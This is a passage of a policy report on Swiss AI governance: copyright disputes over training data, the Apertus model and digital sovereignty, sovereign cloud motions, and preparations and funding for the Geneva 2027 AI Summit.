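Gössi's argument began with competition. AI companies train on Swiss journalism without permission, and some services also fetch current articles, even paywalled ones, and present reworded versions as their own answers. Readers no longer visit the newspaper that paid for the reporting, so it loses income. If this continues, there will be less journalism for people or machines to use, a serious problem for a country that votes as often as Switzerland.

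Andrea Masüger, president of the Swiss Media Association, called the practice "modern-day piracy", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland considers AI data ‘theft’ defence*. Publishers' associations from Switzerland, Germany, Austria and Luxembourg jointly demanded payment, transparency and the naming of sources.

An opt-out does not fully answer these complaints. It leaves owners to object, and they usually cannot tell whether a developer has complied. It also does not affect models already trained on the material. Even the Apertus team, which took more care than the law clearly required, used text from sites whose owners had simply not objected.

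The collecting society ProLitteris, which manages authors' rights, also opposes free use for research. Its paper *The AI revision of the Copyright Act (CopA)* argues that AI projects may begin as research but often have the support of technology companies and sooner or later become products. Apertus fits this description fairly well, since universities developed it, Swisscom is a partner, and anyone may sell services based on it. But the universities give the model away, so they have no sales revenue from which to pay authors.

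### The researchers' objection and the amended text

Schlag told Swissinfo that the motion was badly framed and "equivalent to forbidding the use of the internet". He exaggerated, because Gössi had aimed at commercial services and her text concerned generative AI, not the whole internet. But his concern for Apertus was reasonable. The motion would have barred generative AI services from using the research exception, and a team that trains on millions of websites cannot ask each owner for consent. The small effect of opt-outs in the study by Fan and colleagues does not apply to an opt-in rule, because developers would lose every site that had not agreed, rather than 8% of the text.

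The National Council's science committee (WBK-N) heard representatives of business, research, the media and culture, along with copyright specialists. According to its report, *Besserer Schutz des geistigen Eigentums vor KI-Missbrauch* (2025), the hearing confirmed that copyright protects the form of a work and not the information in it, while AI systems mainly use the information. The committee considered the most promising solution to be a collective scheme that would include works automatically and let owners opt out. It voted 18 to 6 to propose deleting the detailed instructions.

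On 16 September 2025 the National Council adopted the shortened motion by 121 votes to 66, with 8 abstentions. The vote was on the motion as a whole, which the committee minority had wanted to reject outright, so the 66 votes against it do not measure support for opt-in.

The new text still calls for comprehensive protection of journalism and other works, but adds that Switzerland must not fall behind in AI research, development or commercial use. Swissinfo attributed the change to the outcry from scientists. The outcry clearly contributed, but the committee's report also cites competitiveness and compatibility with EU rules, and does not single out ETH Zurich or EPFL.

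The Council of States' committee backed the amended version by 13 votes to 0 in October. Parliament then passed the motion, leaving the Federal Council to work out how to meet both aims.

### The copyright revision in 2026

This work soon became tied to a separate bill. In 2025 the Federal Council had proposed that large online services such as Google pay media companies for showing short extracts of their articles. It had left AI out of the bill because the Gössi motion would deal with it. By 2026 search engines were answering many questions with AI-generated text, and both chambers sent the bill back for the government to take this into account. The Council of States did so in June without a dissenting vote. Publishers may get a better law as a result. However, combining the two projects will probably delay payments to the media by about two years, according to Netzwoche's *Parlament will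 KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025), updated in June 2026.

The Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property (IPI) is preparing the revision. Lena Leuenberger, one of its copyright specialists, presented the plans in Bern on 26 October 2026. *KI und Urheberrecht* (Steiger, 2026) summarises them as clear exclusive rights for owners, extended collective licences and more transparency. An extended licence would let a collecting society grant permission for a whole category of works, including works owned by non-members. The plans also include a right to payment from foreign AI providers and a reversed burden of proof, under which a developer would have to show it had not used a work.

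Leuenberger illustrated the problem with Globi, a blue parrot who has appeared in Swiss children's books since 1932. In the summer of 2026, journalists asked ChatGPT for a new Globi adventure. It produced a rhyming story with pictures and added the publisher's logo without being asked. The publisher believes this infringes its copyright and trademarks but does not intend to sue OpenAI. The best argument for collective licences and a lighter burden of proof is that rights are of little use to small publishers when they are too expensive to enforce.

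Under the plans, the Apertus team could answer a claim about its training data more easily than most companies because it has published the means to rebuild that data. It could also face a licence fee that a public research project would struggle to pay, unless the law makes an exception or sets a low rate for research. In the November 2026 podcast *DAT428 KI und Urheberrecht*, Steiger and Von Gunten called the planned rules restrictive and asked whether they would benefit artists or mainly the companies that exploit their works.

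The work is still at an early stage, and consultation could begin in spring 2027, at about the same time as consultation on the law on the AI Convention. The EU's rules may have changed by the time parliament votes. In November 2026, Germany and 14 other member states asked the Commission to propose a way to strengthen copyright in response to AI, according to *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026).

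## Digital sovereignty and the Geneva AI Summit

The developers and backers of Apertus say it strengthens Switzerland's digital sovereignty, meaning the country's control over the digital systems and data it depends on. In the joint press release of September 2025, Martin Jaggi of EPFL presented the model as a blueprint for "sovereign" AI, and his colleague Antoine Bosselut promised a long-term commitment to "sovereign AI foundations". Daniel Dobos, research director at Swisscom, spoke of an AI ecosystem that "strengthens Switzerland's digital sovereignty". The two ETH Zurich speakers in the release did not use the word, though Christian Wolfrum had used it on behalf of the university in 2023. Swisscom has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells access to Apertus through its "sovereign Swiss AI Platform".

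None of these speakers defined sovereignty, and others disagree about what it requires. Economiesuisse (2026) defines it as the competence to make independent decisions and control risks. The federation wants domestic infrastructure for the core tasks of the state and would otherwise rely on a mix of suppliers, open standards and global cooperation. EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) uses a more demanding definition, the capacity to govern one's own data, infrastructure and models. But C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme for a conference that November, concedes that full technical control is "probably not a realistic goal for any middle power". It describes a more limited form of control as achievable, in which a country can run models on its own machines, audit them, switch between them and keep working if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

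### How much Switzerland controls

Switzerland has the most control over the model itself. Anyone can download Apertus and keep it, so no foreign company or government can take it away. This became more valuable in the first half of 2026, when US export controls restricted foreign nationals' access to leading American models, as C4DT notes. Any downloaded model offers the same protection, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek-R1, but with Apertus a Swiss team can also inspect the training, repeat it and decide how the model should behave. C4DT considers deciding how the model should behave a matter of sovereignty too, because a hospital or court that uses a foreign model also adopts its developer's choices about values.

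The main weakness of Apertus 1.5 is that it does not perform as well as the leading commercial models, so an office that needs the best available system will still have to buy it abroad. Many public tasks are less demanding. In Ticino's translation service for sensitive documents, for example, confidentiality matters more than top scores on reasoning tests. But one cantonal service is weak evidence that Apertus has made Swiss public administration as a whole less dependent on foreign suppliers.

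Control over the training data is partial because the published scripts can rebuild it only while the underlying web archives stay online. For most users, the data they enter into the model matters more, and the safety of that data depends on who operates the machine running the model.

Swiss users can run Apertus on their own servers or through Swisscom. Either option reduces their exposure to laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which can require American providers to hand over data they store abroad. But Switzerland may still have too little suitable computing capacity. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a report on a consultation about the Geneva summit, records complaints that the country lacks production-grade GPUs certified for private or regulated work. The report gives no figures, and Swisscom was already selling access to business customers,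 so the shortage is probably one of scale and certification. Alps cannot easily fill the gap because it is a research machine.

Switzerland depends on other countries most for chips. Alps runs on processors from the American company Nvidia, and training a new version of Apertus takes thousands of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped Swiss purchases of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before the caps applied, but a later US administration could impose similar limits. Alps would keep working if sales stopped, so an embargo would first affect its replacement or expansion.

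A stronger argument for Apertus is that it builds skills. CSCS director Thomas Schulthess described the model in the press release as a way to strengthen AI expertise in research, society and industry. People who have trained one large model can train another, and they are better able to evaluate a foreign one. According to C4DT, Switzerland already has more AI researchers and developers per head than any other country, about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants. The center also warns that the country is cutting its budgets for education, research and innovation.

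Apertus therefore gives Switzerland a fallback model and a team that knows how to build one. Defenders can fairly say that a country of nine million people could hardly expect more, and that the fallback is worth having even if nobody needs it in a normal year. Critics can fairly reply that it is of little use in a crisis unless hospitals, banks and public offices have somewhere to run it. This is an argument for more infrastructure, which parliament took up in 2026.

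### The Juillard motion

In 2024, Charles Juillard, a Centre party member of the Council of States, submitted a motion that instructs the Federal Council to revise the law so that the federal government can promote, co-finance, steer and monitor a sovereign digital infrastructure, including a cloud service and an independent exchange platform. In the text that datenrecht.ch reproduces, Juillard argues that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and that companies should be able to keep their data in Switzerland. He accepts that the country will sometimes need foreign partners but wants Swiss law or international agreements to govern their work. He also asks for a legal definition of sovereignty in cyberspace.

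Although the Federal Council opposed the motion, the Council of States adopted it in March 2026 by 31 votes to 11. The National Council's committee backed it by only 13 to 12, but the full chamber passed it in September by 126 to 66, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026). The government must now prepare the revision.

Much of the disagreement concerned the Swiss Government Cloud, which the federal IT office is building for over CHF 300 million, according to the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH). Cantons, cities and municipalities could use the cloud alongside federal offices, but it will not serve private companies, as The Swiss Times' *National Council approves million-euro loan for new cloud infrastructure* (2024) reported. The committee majority saw this as a gap, since a private hospital or an electricity company may need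 secure hosting as much as a ministry does. It also wanted clearer responsibilities for cybersecurity and AI than earlier motions had provided.

The minority supported greater sovereignty in principle but thought existing law was sufficient. It feared high and unpredictable costs, and expected a new project to draw staff and money from existing projects. Swico, the Swiss digital industry association, made a similar case in its *Sessionsempfehlungen Herbstsession 2026* (2026) and reported that the Federal Council also doubted the need for the motion. The Federal Office for Cybersecurity (OFCS) had already begun some of the legal work, drafting rules under an earlier motion on protecting essential data, and C4DT had summarised one of its workshops.

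The opponents' argument about cost is stronger than their argument about existing law. The motion sets no budget and does not specify how much of the infrastructure the state should own. Existing laws allow the government to build a cloud for itself, but they do not necessarily allow it to co-finance one for companies, and the work on data security does not clearly cover that either.

Juillard's text mentions "research institutes" as partners, alongside the cantons and the private sector, but it does not name ETH Zurich, EPFL or Alps or give them a task. A separate motion on a national AI strategy, which datenrecht.ch also reproduces in part, names the two universities as examples of institutions whose research the government should promote. The universities may well help build the new infrastructure, but the new law or a later contract would have to give them that role.

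### ICAIN and the first summits

Switzerland also offers its computing power to other countries by supporting the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which connects CSCS, ETH Zurich, EPFL and foreign partners. ICAIN aims to help governments, international organisations and researchers build AI systems for public purposes when they lack the computers or expertise to do so alone. The foreign ministry's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (FDFA, 2026) describes this purpose but names no completed project and gives no figure for the computing time that partners have received. ICAIN's results are therefore much harder to judge than those of the Swiss AI Initiative, which has published a model.

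Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul hosted the second in May 2024. Albert Rösti attended the Bletchley summit and the third, in Paris in February 2025, where he said that Switzerland would like to host one. In June the government announced that it would seek to host the 2027 summit in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025).

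The reasons appear in internal papers that Rösti's department (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA) wrote for the Federal Council, later released under the transparency law. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (UVEK and EDA, 2026) shows that officials hoped to present Switzerland as a centre of AI innovation and a mediator between rival powers. They also wanted to protect Geneva's position, because UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy to New York and the Gulf states were competing to attract international organisations. As part of the case for the summit, the officials cited Apertus, the language model that ETH Zurich and EPFL were still training, as a Swiss contribution to AI sovereignty.

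There is no formal procedure for choosing a host, but the current host has a large say in who hosts next. Swiss officials had been in contact with India, host of the fourth summit, since December 2024. They co-chaired working groups for that summit and planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Other countries also wanted to host the 2027 summit, and by December 2025 India had still not given a firm answer. The draft budget set aside CHF 130,000 for the bid, including a Swiss stand and event in New Delhi. President Guy Parmelin secured Geneva as the venue when he met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi on 19 February 2026.

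### The April 2026 workshop

In October 2025 UVEK and EDA briefed federal offices and outside groups on the planned summit and asked them to suggest themes. They received more than 80 responses. At the government's invitation, ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, then hosted a workshop at the GenAI Zürich conference on 1 April 2026. Thomas Schneider of OFCOM and Markus Reubi of the foreign ministry moderated. The smaller discussion groups were led by Dobos of Swisscom and Katharina Frey of ICAIN and ETH Zurich, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

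The 42 participants included Daniel Naeff and Hanna Brahme of the ETH AI Center, several others from ETH Zurich, and Jaggi from EPFL. Nvidia and Amazon Web Services also sent people. Taking part gave the center a clearer role in federal AI policy than it had before 2025, though its staff were advising on a conference, not a law.

The organisers combined the discussion with 55 written submissions. Many contributors were tired of summits that end in declarations and wanted toolkits, audit templates and pilot projects that people could use afterwards. They repeatedly proposed Apertus as a flagship Swiss contribution. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace concluded that the summit should help put trustworthy AI into practice and not become "a universal treaty process".

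The organisers note that the findings are not statistically representative. The support for Apertus came partly from people with a stake in it. Jaggi, who co-led Apertus, took part in the workshop and sent a written submission, and Swisscom sells access to the model. The consultation ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to individuals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ETH Zurich and EPFL participants agreed with the conclusion about a treaty.

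### The plan for Geneva and its funding

The summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, which are AI as a source of prosperity for all and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. In August 2026 the Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. She coordinates the preparations, and Rösti's department leads the work within the administration. The preliminary "Road to Geneva" events include C4DT's conference on AI sovereignty, where Bosselut was due to speak about Apertus.

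The summit's main event will cost about CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). UVEK and EDA originally budgeted about CHF 5 million and estimated that Britain spent about CHF 43 million on the Bletchley Park summit. They proposed a meeting of ministers because heads of state would have added several million francs in security and protocol costs. They also wanted to hold it alongside AI for Good, a large conference that the International Telecommunication Union runs in Geneva, to share costs and visitors.

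The Federal Council did not want to spend extra money, which left a funding gap of about CHF 2 million. Joël Mesot, the president of ETH Zurich, told Rösti's department that companies and other organisations could close it within months, and he offered to help. By December 2025 the organisers had pledges of CHF 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations, civil society groups and universities, of which CHF 1.75 million was confirmed in writing. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Rösti was confident the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget.

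The Federal Council promised in August 2026 that sponsors would not affect the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Yet a sponsorship sheet among the released papers offered anyone who gave CHF 250,000 or more a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a VIP dinner. Panellists do not negotiate the outcome, but selling panel places is hard to reconcile with the promise about the agenda, unless the organisers have since withdrawn the offer.

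### The dispute over binding rules

Rösti wants the summit to be open to many participants but cautious about rules. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, he called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Two days later he said international AI governance was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). This matches the government's preference for light regulation at home.

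By early October, National Council members from every parliamentary group were asking the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter (2026) in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported that thirty members from both chambers of parliament had also founded a parliamentary group on AI.

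Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council, made the most far-reaching demand. In the autumn session, she and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion that would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit to start an international process. The process would aim for an agreement, binding under international law and as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, although it shares part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

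The Federal Council is more sympathetic to a separate motion from all the parliamentary groups, which asks for an ambitious summit and the money to pay for it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council who supports that motion, says the government recommends accepting it. The Federal Council therefore probably objects more to the binding agreement in de Ventura's text than to putting severe risks on the agenda.

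Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, argues that extreme AI risks need international rules like those that already exist for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. He says AI companies still largely test their own models, and he would like Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become an independent testing body for AI. He also proposes a decentralised "AI CERN", to which Switzerland would contribute Apertus and Alps. Andrey is a politician, and he does not attribute this plan for the universities' work to ETH Zurich or EPFL.

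De Ventura asks only for the start of a treaty process, which a group of willing states could begin in Geneva without agreement from everyone. The best argument against seeking a treaty there is that the United States and China, which produce the most capable models, may refuse to join. Several workshop participants thought that progress on security depended on the major powers. A host that campaigns for a treaty could also find it harder to mediate. Voluntary toolkits would be easier to produce, but they would not oblige a company to stop a dangerous project.

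Parliament may not decide on de Ventura's motion before the summit opens. She submitted it about nine months before the opening, and Juillard's motion took more than two years to pass both chambers.
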